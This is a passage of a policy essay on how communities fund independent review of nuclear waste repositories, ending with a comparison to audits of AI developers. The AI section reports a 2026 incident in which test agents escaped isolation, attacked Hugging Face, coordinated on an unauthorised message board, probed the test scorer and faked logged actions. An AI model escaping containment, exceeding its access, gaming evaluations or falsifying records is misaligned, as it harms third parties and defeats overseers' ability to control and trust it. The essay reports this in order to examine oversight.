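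The commission first hired the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), an American non-profit often critical of the nuclear industry. Its report, *Examen critique du programme de recherche de l'ANDRA* (Appel, Daemen and colleagues, 2004), assessed whether Andra was doing the right research to find out if the site could contain long-lived, highly radioactive waste. The team included Rod Ewing, who later chaired the US federal board that had reviewed Yucca Mountain.

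Arjun Makhijani, who led the project, presented the work on 12 and 13 September 2005, the year of a national public debate on the waste. *Évaluation du programme de recherche de l'ANDRA concernant le site de Bure* (Makhijani, 2005) mainly examines whether Andra's programme as a whole would allow valid scientific judgements about the site. The reviewers took their main criteria from the French safety rule for deep disposal, which lists the data an implementer needs and sets a dose criterion of 0.25 millisieverts a year. This choice was sensible because Andra could have dismissed the team as opponents, but had to meet the same rule itself.

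The review also came early enough for local people to question the research while the national decision was still open. A 1991 law had given researchers 15 years to study what to do with the waste, after which parliament would consider the results. The commission received the review in December 2004, a year before Andra completed its main scientific report on the clay and before parliament passed the 2006 law in favour of deep disposal.

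In 2006 the commission asked for a second reading of Andra's borehole logs, the instrument records that show how the rock changes with depth. This time it asked the scientific committee of the national association of local information commissions (ANCLI). The commission gave the experts Andra's geological reference document of 2001 and its report of December 2005 to work from. ANCLI's *Rapport relatif à la demande du CLIS de Bure* (2006) acknowledges the very large scale of Andra's research and its rigorous methods of analysis and modelling. Reviewing another organisation's logs is much cheaper than drilling, but the reviewers still depend on that organisation's choice of boreholes.

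Five years later, in *Examen Critique du Programme de l'Andra sur les Recherches Effectuées* (Daemen, Danko and colleagues, 2011), IEER examined the research in the underground laboratory and how Andra had used it to choose an area for detailed study. Andra believed that the clay had much the same properties across about 250 square kilometres around the laboratory, and had selected about 30 square kilometres of that area. Nobody had dug a tunnel in the rock where the repository would be, so its safety case would depend partly on whether results from the laboratory also applied a few kilometres away.

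Changes in Cigéo are hard to trace to particular reviews. Andra had to continue its research whatever the commission's experts thought, and several national bodies were reviewing the same work. If Andra later studied a subject that IEER had raised, it might have done so anyway.

### Hot water under the site

Bure has warm, salty water in deep rocks below the clay. Somebody might one day drill through the repository to reach the heat, just as an oil company might drill through the one in New Mexico. Under the French safety rule, the implementer, Andra, should therefore avoid sites of particular geothermal interest. Andra drilled to about 2 kilometres in 2008 and concluded that the geothermal resource at Bure was ordinary.

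In 2013 the commission hired Geowatt, a Swiss geothermal consultancy, to study the question. Geowatt concluded that people could already exploit the heat economically with suitable techniques. Opponents of Cigéo took this as proof that Andra had chosen a forbidden site. Andra maintained that the area was no more attractive than much of the surrounding region.

Geowatt and Andra could both be right. A resource can be worth using and still be quite common, in which case a future driller would have little reason to pick Bure over another site nearby. But the risk to the repository depends on whether anyone drills there, and Geowatt's finding suggests this is somewhat more likely than a reader of Andra's study would have thought. Andra's safety case already included a scenario in which somebody drills into the repository, so it was more useful to ask how likely and how harmful that would be.

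Environmental groups sued Andra, accusing it of understating the site's geothermal potential. An appeal court in Versailles rejected their claim in 2017, France's highest civil court upheld the ruling in 2018, and Andra kept the site. The judges were deciding whether Andra had done something wrong, not how attractive the heat might be in 500 years.

### The Bure commission since 2024

The commission has also worked with the state's own experts during the review of Andra's application to build Cigéo. IRSN, then the public institute for nuclear safety expertise, organised a technical dialogue with the commission and the national association (IRSN, 2024). The institute became part of the nuclear safety authority in 2025, and the authority's June 2025 report mentions another such dialogue (ASNR, 2025).

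These meetings give local people access to specialists who have read the whole application. The commission could hardly afford to hire specialists to do that itself. Local people can also put questions to the reviewers before they finish their report. But the specialists work for the regulator, so if the commission doubts the regulator's judgement, it still needs someone else to ask.

The Bure commission also hears from the national evaluation commission, a panel of 12 unpaid scientists and engineers that parliament established in 1991 to assess research on radioactive waste. CNE2's *Présentation du rapport N° 18 de la Commission nationale d'évaluation* (2025) describes the panel's members as independent of the French nuclear industry. They presented their latest report to the Bure commission on 13 January 2025. The panel reaches its own conclusions, but national law sets its task, whereas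 IEER and Geowatt answered the local commission's questions.

According to a report from the 2025–26 session of the Assemblée nationale, Andra will have to supply more evidence at each major milestone, from the start of a pilot phase until the repository partly opens, currently expected around 2050. The commission could order a second opinion at any of those milestones, if it has the money and can find reviewers willing to learn about the site.

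## What the schemes share and where they differ

In each of the main schemes, the recipient chose its own experts, and the nuclear industry or the implementer provided the money for at least part of the time. The schemes differed in who could stop the funding, what the experts could see and whether the recipient could refuse the repository.

| Recipient | Source of money | Who approves spending | Who picks the experts | Access to data | Right to publish | Formal power | What limited or ended the money |
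|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish host municipalities | Waste fund | Debt Office; appeals go to the government | Municipality | By contract with SKB during the site investigation | Yes; the fund pays for public information | Veto, which Östhammar chose not to use | List of permitted purposes; SEK 10 million a year each |
| Swedish environmental organisations | Waste fund to 2017, then state budget | State authorities; from 2018 the regulator | The organisations | Consultation and court documents | Yes, but the fund paid for little public information | Comments and appeals | Fund support ended before the court hearing |
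| EEG, New Mexico | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | EEG | Legal right from 1992 | Yes, without the Department's approval | Advice only | Department cut the budget; EEG closed in 2004 |
| Nevada and its counties | Waste fund | Congress sets the sum; the Department pays it | State or county | Own measurements; Nye County had a representative on site | Yes, with limits on campaigning | State veto that Congress could override | Bans on certain uses; no money when Congress voted none |
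| South Bruce, Canada | NWMO | NWMO agrees the yearly budget | Municipality | What the NWMO released | Yes | Could leave the selection process | Leaving would have ended the money |
| Swiss cantons | Waste producers in part, cantons for the rest | Cantons; producers decide what to contribute | Cantonal ministers | Nagra's reports; it left one request for scoring details unmet | Yes | Recommendations | Producers' payments are voluntary |
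| Bure commission, France | Half state, half waste companies | Commission | Commission | Andra's reports and borehole logs | Yes | Advice only | The commission's budget |

### Who controls the money and the data

Who provides the money seems to matter less than who can stop it. Swedish reactor owners pay for Östhammar's work but cannot reject its funding claims, because the Debt Office decides them. The Department of Energy paid for EEG and set its budget, so it could announce a cut of more than half in a single year. The NWMO had similar control over South Bruce's funding, though nothing in the published record suggests that it used that control to punish criticism.

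Having an independent body pay out the money doesn't help if the law defines what it can fund too narrowly. The Debt Office had no stake in the repository, but it refused Östhammar money to review SKB's research programme. The Riksdag has since widened the law (Svensk författningssamling, 2024).

Östhammar bargained for its access to data. It let SKB investigate the site only on condition that SKB give the municipality unlimited access to the results, keep it up to date and pay due attention to the views of its reference group (Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen, *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel*, 2021). South Bruce also volunteered but obtained no such right. A host probably has its best chance to demand data before it lets anyone drill.

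None of the schemes in the table combined secure money for a full technical review, a guaranteed right to data and a dependable power to refuse. Östhammar came closest during SKB's site investigation, when it had the contract and the veto, but the fund then paid only for what residents needed to know. EEG had the strongest right to data but no power to refuse.

None of the funders said they stopped because of poor technical work. The Department of Energy blamed EEG's financial management, the Swedish government said the repository process had become more technical, and Congress stopped paying for Yucca Mountain altogether. A recipient therefore can't protect its funding just by doing good technical reviews.

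### How good is the evidence that reviewers changed anything?

The most convincing evidence would be a dated recommendation, a later change by the implementer, and the implementer's own statement that it made the change because of the recommendation. EEG's work on fluid injection meets this test, because the Department recorded that it added the scenario to its safety case in response to EEG's report, although this changed only the analysis and not the repository.

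The best-known physical change is the relocation of WIPP after the WIPP-12 borehole struck brine. Nobody disputes the move, and its timing fits the detailed account of why it happened, but that account comes from EEG's own staff. The site decision at Nördlich Lägern is just as well documented, but the regulator had objected before the cantons' experts published their report. Nye County's wells are also among the best-supported examples, since the Department and the regulator's contractor both recorded that the Department relied on them. There, the hired experts improved the evidence for the safety case without changing the design.

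Questions that an implementer had to answer are weaker evidence but easier to document. In the 1990s, Östhammar's reference group commissioned a regional university to review SKB's work. In 2000, SKB printed the group's questions and proposed corrections, with its responses, in the final report of its preliminary study. SKB also added to its research before the municipality agreed to the next stage.

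Funding can help a community ask better questions, but some procedure has to make the implementer answer them, and that duty doesn't always depend on the funding. In March 2024, SKB sent the court a 31-page reply to Östhammar municipality, the local nature conservation society and several state agencies (SKB 2024). At the time, the waste fund could not pay Östhammar to write its comments on that case. SKB replied because a court was hearing its application. Nevada had the opposite experience. More than 200 objections were admitted, but the hearing stopped before anyone argued the technical evidence.

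The evidence that funding improved consultation is reasonable, but it has little bearing on safety. The official Swedish evaluation of 2008 found that funded organisations had improved the consultations. Östhammar also wanted a yearly forum with SKB so that the municipality would remain an active party after the permit, according to Östhammars kommun's *Yttrande över SKB:s begäran om tillstånd enligt miljöbalken* (2023). The government made such meetings a condition of its 2022 approval. SKB had first proposed the forum as a possible permit condition, so the municipality can claim only part of the credit.

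The only evidence for some effects is the recipient's own account. For example, Nye County reported better tunnelling practices and EEG reported better air monitors. Both claims are plausible, but each organisation had a reason to show that its grant was worthwhile. At Bure, the reviews are easy to find, but it is hard to find any change in the project that resulted from them.

### Why cause is hard to show

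Implementers usually receive advice from several reviewers at once, so a change that follows one report may have had another cause. The record can also understate reviewers' influence, because an implementer that expects a hostile reviewer to read an appendix may correct it before publication, leaving no recommendation or visible change.

The recipients were also unusual communities. Sweden funded municipalities that had a veto, and Congress funded a state that was prepared to sue. SKB and the Department of Energy had good reason to be careful with them even without hired experts. Comparing them with communities that had neither money nor power would mix the effect of the funding with the effect of the power.

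Researchers can't judge hired reviewers by which repositories leak, because that may not be known for 50,000 years. The number of corrections is a poor substitute, because a long list could reflect good reviewers or a bad safety case. One way to learn more would be to give reviewers randomly chosen chapters of a safety case and compare the implementer's later corrections in those chapters with its corrections in the rest, but none of these schemes did this.

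### Finland did without

Finland has gone further than any of these countries, and it did so without equivalent funding. Its host municipality, Eurajoki, had a veto like Östhammar's, but Finnish municipalities could not get money to review the plans of Posiva, the implementer. Loviisa, another candidate, asked for such money in the late 1990s and did not receive it. Instead, the four candidates were invited to join a cooperation group for social science research on nuclear waste, according to Kari and colleagues.

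Eurajoki left safety to STUK, Finland's radiation and nuclear safety regulator. In its 2013 comments on the construction licence, Eurajoki relied entirely on STUK's assessment and proposed no further conditions. Eurajoki's slides, which the Municipality of South Bruce put online, describe STUK as a highly valued regulator that "verifies safety at all stages". Eurajoki mostly dealt with Posiva and the power company TVO through joint committees. One of these, set up to discuss cooperation with Posiva, prepared Eurajoki's statement on the decision to accept the repository in 2000.

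Kari and colleagues call this a "bystander partnership", in contrast to Sweden's "involved partnership". They say Finnish municipalities showed little interest in building their own expertise partly because they lacked the money, but also because people regarded nuclear waste as a purely technical matter, trust in STUK was exceptionally high, and the main public forum, the environmental impact assessment, excluded safety questions. It is also harder for outsiders to follow what happened in Eurajoki, because the researchers repeatedly asked TVO for the minutes of the joint committee formed in 2013 and never got them.

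Posiva applied for an operating licence on 30 December 2021, and STUK found deficiencies in the application material, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end*. The ministry extended STUK's deadline three times, as World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reported. STUK then concluded that Posiva met the safety requirements for the licence, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026).

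The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026. It runs to the end of 2070 and allows Posiva to dispose of fuel containing up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, or about 3,300 canisters, according to OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026). STUK still has to inspect the facility before the first canister goes in, and Posiva had no start date when the licence was announced, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Finnland* (2026).

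Finland shows that a community can accept a repository, and a regulator can license one, without the country paying for local experts. It doesn't rule out that such experts sometimes find things a regulator misses. A licence shows that STUK, the Finnish regulator, was satisfied, but without a funded review we can't know whether one would have found something else.

Too much else was different as well. Eurajoki already had a nuclear power station, a large income from it and a regulator its residents trusted. A community with none of these might react differently to being told to rely on the authorities. Finland may also have benefited from scrutiny in Sweden. Posiva uses copper canisters surrounded by clay, much like SKB's, and developed the lid-welding method with SKB. Its engineers could follow the Swedish dispute over copper corrosion without anyone in Eurajoki paying for an expert. How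 much they gained is unclear, but the Swedish scrutiny makes Finland a poor example of a project examined only by its regulator.

### What the reviewers cost

The Swedish fund paid out SEK 4,053 million in 2024, according to Kärnavfallsfonden's *Disbursements* (2025). The ceiling in Svensk författningssamling (2018) is SEK 10 million a year for each municipality:

10 ÷ 4,053 = 0.25 per cent.

If both host municipalities received the maximum, they would get SEK 20 million, or 0.49 per cent of the year's payments. Adding the former ceiling of SEK 3.5 million for all environmental organisations together would bring the total to SEK 23.5 million, or 0.58 per cent. The municipalities actually received SEK 4.6 million in 2024, or 0.11 per cent.

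These percentages look a little low because the fund also pays for dismantling reactors. The payments to SKB, about SEK 1.86 billion in 2024, are a fairer comparison, and SEK 23.5 million is about 1.3 per cent of that.

The spent-fuel repository should take roughly 70 years to build, fill and close. Funding two municipalities at the maximum for that long would cost SEK 1.4 billion, ignoring inflation and interest, or about 0.9 per cent of the project's estimated cost of SEK 150 billion. The funding would roughly break even if it gave a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a mistake that would cost SEK 14 billion to fix. Nobody knows the real probability, but mistakes underground are expensive, and WIPP could be moved cheaply only because excavation had not begun.

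The schemes have costs beyond the fees. The Debt Office thought it might need another full-time official, whose salary could be a noticeable addition to grants of SEK 4.6 million. SKB's staff also have to answer the questions. If a reviewer's objection held up construction for a year and turned out to be wrong, the delay could cost far more than either. In its bill, the Swedish government (Regeringen) expected the wider rules of 2024 to increase the burden on the fund only marginally, but that estimate covered payments from the fund, not the cost of delay.

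The Swedish figures are also for people who mainly read other people's work. A host that wants to take its own measurements needs much more. Nevada received $11 million in 1988–89 alone, and Nye County had to drill 7 kilometres of boreholes.

### Does review money buy consent?

The cases suggest that consent has more to do with other money than with review funding. Nevada received tens of millions of dollars for reviews but never consented to the repository, while Eurajoki agreed to host one without any review money. A council that takes money from the nuclear industry may still feel obliged to give something back, and its officials may come to depend on the project for their jobs.

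Eurajoki's 1982 strategic plan opposed a repository, but by the mid-1990s the municipality had changed its position. In March 1999 it asked the government for a higher property tax rate on repositories, and the government proposed one six months later. *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (Kojo 2008) examines the negotiations between the municipality and the companies in the same period. By 2010 TVO and Posiva were paying about 90 per cent of Eurajoki's property tax revenue, which came to almost a third of all its tax revenue. According to the German broadcaster DW, the municipality had campaigned against other towns to get the repository.

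Östhammar had financial reasons to agree too. In 2009 SKB and the two Swedish municipalities settled on a development programme worth €160–216 million, with 75 per cent going to the municipality that did not get the repository. Östhammar was chosen, so its share was €40–54 million. It could claim at most about €1 million a year for reviews, and had to spend that on the permitted work. Giving the loser the larger share was clever, because a council that asked awkward questions would lose less money if it was not chosen.

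The objection is stronger when applied to the terms of the funding. South Bruce would have lost its review funding by withdrawing, so the people who had to read the critical reports also had a reason to keep the process going. A better contract would continue the payments for a year or two after a refusal and keep them separate from community benefits such as fire engines and tax revenue. According to Kari and colleagues, the NEA lists such benefits as a normal part of a partnership between host and implementer, so councils will usually be offered review funding and benefits at about the same time.

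### Does it pay for opposition?

Public funding sometimes goes to opponents. Nevada used its grants to oppose the repository, and MKG received nearly all its income from the waste fund or the state. Companies that have to pay a fee can reasonably object when part of it goes to people who want their reactors closed.

But local opposition began before the funding did. Protests forced SKB to stop test drilling in 1985, over a decade before Swedish municipalities had any right to funding for reviews. In Finland, local resistance in Ikaalinen stopped TVO's investigations in 1986, when they had barely begun. Refusing to pay for experts would not have prevented either protest, and would only have made it harder for the protesters to find out whether their concerns about the rock were correct.

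Hired reviewers have also agreed with implementers more often than this objection implies. EEG accepted five of the seven proposed changes to WIPP's seals, and the Swiss cantons' experts supported dropping three of the four areas Nagra wanted to set aside. Reviewers who accept most of a proposal are more useful to everyone, including the implementer, because their remaining objections are harder to dismiss.

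Some host communities want critics to take part. Östhammar municipality had chosen to make it easier for local associations to participate, and in May 2018 its municipal board considered guidelines for supporting them (Östhammars kommun, 2018). The support depended on money from the waste fund, which the government later ruled out.

A payer can ban lobbying and litigation without controlling what the experts conclude. In Nevada, auditors found that about 3 per cent of the early grants went to improper uses, a tolerable rate given that the state was in conflict with the agency paying it. Better evidence about the reviews won't settle whether companies should have to fund their opponents at all, because that is a question of fairness. Tax money avoids that problem, though the Swedish organisations found yearly grants less secure.

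### Do rival experts confuse lay judges?

A council has an easier job with one trusted adviser than with two who disagree. Eurajoki's residents trusted STUK strongly and the national government much less. Some of the evidence for their trust in STUK comes from earlier survey work reported in *Community Divided* (Kari, Kojo and Litmanen, 2010). A second set of experts might have weakened that trust without finding anything wrong, and councillors might then have voted for whichever side they already preferred.

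Hearing only one expert hides disagreement among experts without resolving it. Trusting a regulator is useful if the regulator is good, but lay people have few ways to check whether it is. One encouraging sign is that STUK has been willing to ask Posiva for better material. Councillors could learn more than this from an outside specialist who had read the same material and reached the same conclusion as STUK.

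Östhammar's council reached a decision despite years of disagreement among experts. Between 2011 and 2013 the municipality ran intensive courses for its repository organisation on subjects from chemistry and thermodynamics to environmental ethics. It had representatives in SKB's reference group on copper corrosion, and in 2016 it brought every council member into its own reference group. The council approved the repository in October 2020, while scientists were still arguing about copper, but the vote doesn't show how well the councillors understood the dispute.

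The research on these two municipalities is based largely on the municipalities' own documents. It can describe how they organised advice, but it can't measure whether councillors with two experts judged better than councillors with one. The NEA argues that people who frame the questions together get better and more legitimate answers, especially on contentious subjects. That is sensible, because some apparent disagreements, such as the one over hot water at Bure, arise when the two sides answer different questions.

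A council could ask its own expert and the implementer's to write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and which measurement would settle the dispute. This would clear up much of the confusion. If two competent experts still disagree about how likely something is, the councillors have to decide whom to believe, but they can at least check who pays each expert and which questions each has failed to answer.

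## Who checks AI developers' safety evidence, and who pays

AI developers produce most of the evidence on the safety of their own systems, as SKB and the NWMO do for repositories. They have also usually decided which outsiders may examine it and how much those outsiders may publish. New laws in Illinois and California and a voluntary accord signed at the White House should bring in more auditors, but the developers will usually pay them.

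### What developers publish

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model and which safeguards it added. Some developers also write risk reports about the dangers of their models more generally. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to publish, with each new model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their own safety framework. A system card that covers all this meets the requirement.

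A system card can list dozens of test results without explaining why, together, they show that a release is safe. In a safety case, the structured argument that repository developers have to write, the company has to explain this reasoning, which gives critics a specific argument to challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI as "nascent".

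Developers publish much less about models that never leave the company. In Illinois, the duty to publish begins when a developer makes a model available to someone else. For internal use, large developers instead send the state's emergency management agency a summary of their risk assessments, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from freedom of information requests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models the company has released, but it covers internal ones only in some cases, when the risk comes from a model evading the company's oversight. This exception matters because a model OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible for the company's worst-documented summer.

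### What an outsider can check

Anyone can question a released model and compare its behaviour with the system card. This works for simple claims, such as that the model refuses a certain kind of request, but it works badly for dangerous abilities because the public version has filters that hide them. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside OpenAI, such filters interfered with its analysis of hacking records until the company gave it a version without them.

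The developer keeps most of the evidence that could contradict its system card, including the full records of test runs, the model's written reasoning, the training data and any unreleased models. So an outsider can't tell whether the developer repeated a test and reported the better result.

Nye County could drill its own wells at Yucca Mountain and find out what the Department of Energy had missed. Outside experts can't independently test an unreleased AI model in the same way, because the developer holds the only copies.

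### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and both published reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

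Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, six of them similar to ones METR had proposed earlier for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI also chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' use of other unauthorised message boards since May and their intrusion into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR was not to judge the company's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

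According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents, but not the internal model behind nearly all the rest, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. The investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

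METR got better data by pointing out what was missing. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in its second draft report that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited it back to study 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. This was a good check, but it relied on message board records that also came from OpenAI.

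Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR warned that Sol made errors that the investigators missed for some time, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have lied. The records were also slightly unreliable because agents had faked some of their own logged actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though METR found only small-scale tests of this. Nuclear reviewers have to worry about poor measurements, but the site they are studying can't alter the records.

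METR followed its usual policy of taking no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. That is at least a fifth of the annual budget of EEG, New Mexico's review group. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on a California state senator's website, highlighted this cost and the fact that OpenAI had covered it. A reviewer who refused the free use would have needed another way to work through the records.

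### What METR could publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR said at the front of the report that, except where noted, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

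METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it knew while drafting its report that the findings might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It was unusually frank in admitting that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stood by its conclusions. An AI company could get rid of outside investigators more easily than the Department of Energy got rid of EEG, because it would only have to stop inviting them, whereas the Department had to cut a budget.

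METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. On the day the reports came out, Forlini (2026) pointed to matters that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

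The precedent is useful because the public got an account of the attack that OpenAI had not written. But the critic's complaint about the terms is fair, since OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the evidence and removed what it considered confidential. METR didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and wasn't tasked with checking it, so neither report should count as confirming the other.

### Government reviewers in Britain and the EU

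The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government and answers to ministers. It tests models that developers agree to share, and it can publish uncomfortable results. In its own report, METR cites an incident report from the institute as evidence that other companies' agents had also improvised unauthorised message boards. But the institute has no legal right to access models, so a developer that disliked its findings could refuse the next request.

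The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers. It is part of the European Commission and is publicly funded. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine developers that refuse. Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, so residents who want to examine the evidence may see little more than the office's conclusions.

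Both bodies are more like the nuclear regulators than like Östhammar's hired experts. They can employ specialists and examine material that the public can't see, but they choose their questions on behalf of a government.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It covers companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

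From 2028, each of these companies must hire an auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the result.

The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. This is much better than METR's position, because the auditor doesn't have to negotiate for access. But the company can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor working from memory will find it hard to show a colleague why a number looks wrong.

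The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. The state agency and the attorney general can request access to the report, though the company may redact that version too. If they receive an unredacted copy, the public can't obtain it under the state's freedom of information law.

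The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, which requires it to write a framework and follow it, but doesn't review whether the model is safe. The company chooses the thresholds in that framework. For example, it could decide that a model needs extra safeguards only when it gives an expert, rather than a novice, substantial help with a dangerous virus. The auditor could confirm that the company applied this threshold correctly, while a biologist working for somebody else might think it was far too high. In nuclear waste, by contrast, a public authority sets the dose limit, and the implementer has to meet it.

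The ban on paying for results also leaves auditors with an incentive to be lenient. An auditor who writes a harsh report still gets this year's fee, but the company can hire a more lenient one next year. South Bruce's reviewers worked for the municipality, which at least had its own reasons to want accurate advice.

Under the act, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and the state reviews the report. The act does not provide for an outside investigation of the incident, so one like METR's would still depend on an invitation.

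### California approves auditors but doesn't require audits

California took a lighter approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as official verifiers of AI systems and when they should lose that status. A verifier must be competent and not controlled by the company it assesses, but it can charge that company market rates.

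SB 813 explicitly lets companies build and run AI systems in California without an audit. A company might still want one to use in court. If its AI harmed somebody, the audit would be relevant evidence but wouldn't settle the case.

Each verifier has to send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on any funding changes that could affect its independence. The report will help people judge the verifier, but it doesn't have to include the verifier's findings about any particular model.

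The second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as chapter 178 of that year's laws. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) examined an earlier version that would have let the public report misconduct by auditors. The state agency expected that version to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. Even the lower figure is more than twice the maximum that Sweden's waste fund can pay both host municipalities. The money would have paid for a system to track auditors, but not for any audits.

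### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control under the agreement: each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoints an independent committee of its board to oversee the whole arrangement.

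The accord creates no government-appointed auditor, so the companies choose their own evaluators. It also sets no common method of testing, though the signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. The evaluators report to the board committee, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord's four layers include no promise to publish those reports, so although a board can act quickly on a damning audit, outsiders might never learn of it.

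Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. This could fix one weakness of METR's investigation, because they can watch a test as it happens instead of reconstructing it from records the company selected. Nye County's representative at Yucca Mountain had a similar advantage. The value of the pledges will depend on their terms, especially whether the evaluators can choose their own questions, publish without the company's consent and stay after an unwelcome report.

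The federal government has its own review, which is voluntary for developers. In June 2026, Trump ordered a framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reported.

The table compares the terms on which these reviewers work.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who grants access | What the public sees | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
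| UK AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | Developer, by agreement | Reports the institute chooses to publish | UK ministers |
| EU AI Office | EU budget | Commission can demand it under the AI Act | Conclusions, subject to confidentiality rules | European Commission |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI | Report, after OpenAI's redactions | No public authority |
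| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Developer | Developer, which must provide what the audit needs | Summary and redacted report | Developer as client; the state can request the report |
| California verifier | Assessed company may pay | Assessed company, by agreement | Verifier's methods, but not necessarily its findings | State agency, for its official status |
| Evaluator under the accord | Not specified; presumably the company | Company | No duty to publish | Committee of the company's board |

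### What citizens, councils and civil society get

Under the Illinois act, a member of the public can report a critical safety incident, and the state may review the report. Residents can't sue a developer under the act, according to LegiScan's summary. The same summary mentions fees and penalties for developers, but no grants to community groups. The audit provisions don't give local authorities a right to see anything beyond the published version, or a say in choosing the auditor or the questions.

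California's SB 813 requires the agency to consult "as appropriate" with any of a long list of bodies, including civil society groups and local agencies. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer groups, unions and councils are not guaranteed a seat, and SB 813 gives them no money to take part and no access to a developer's evidence.

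The US government offers similar contact. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), dated 26 October, reports that the force will coordinate with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. These groups may be able to influence the force's report, but the announcement didn't include funding for them to hire specialists.

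Some advocacy groups are still trying to find out how the federal review works. On 9 September, they asked Trump to publish the framework behind his June order, according to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They asked only for the rules, without which a group can't tell which risks the government examines before a release, let alone check whether it examined them well.

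For now, the redacted Illinois audits may be the most useful material these groups can expect. Suppose an Illinois county wants to know in 2028 whether an AI model its hospitals use could help someone attack their computer systems. The county can download the audit report and pay a security specialist to read it. But the specialist may find that the company removed the relevant pages for cybersecurity reasons, and will have no right to ask the auditor what was in them.

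## Could lay overseers of AI be funded in the same way?

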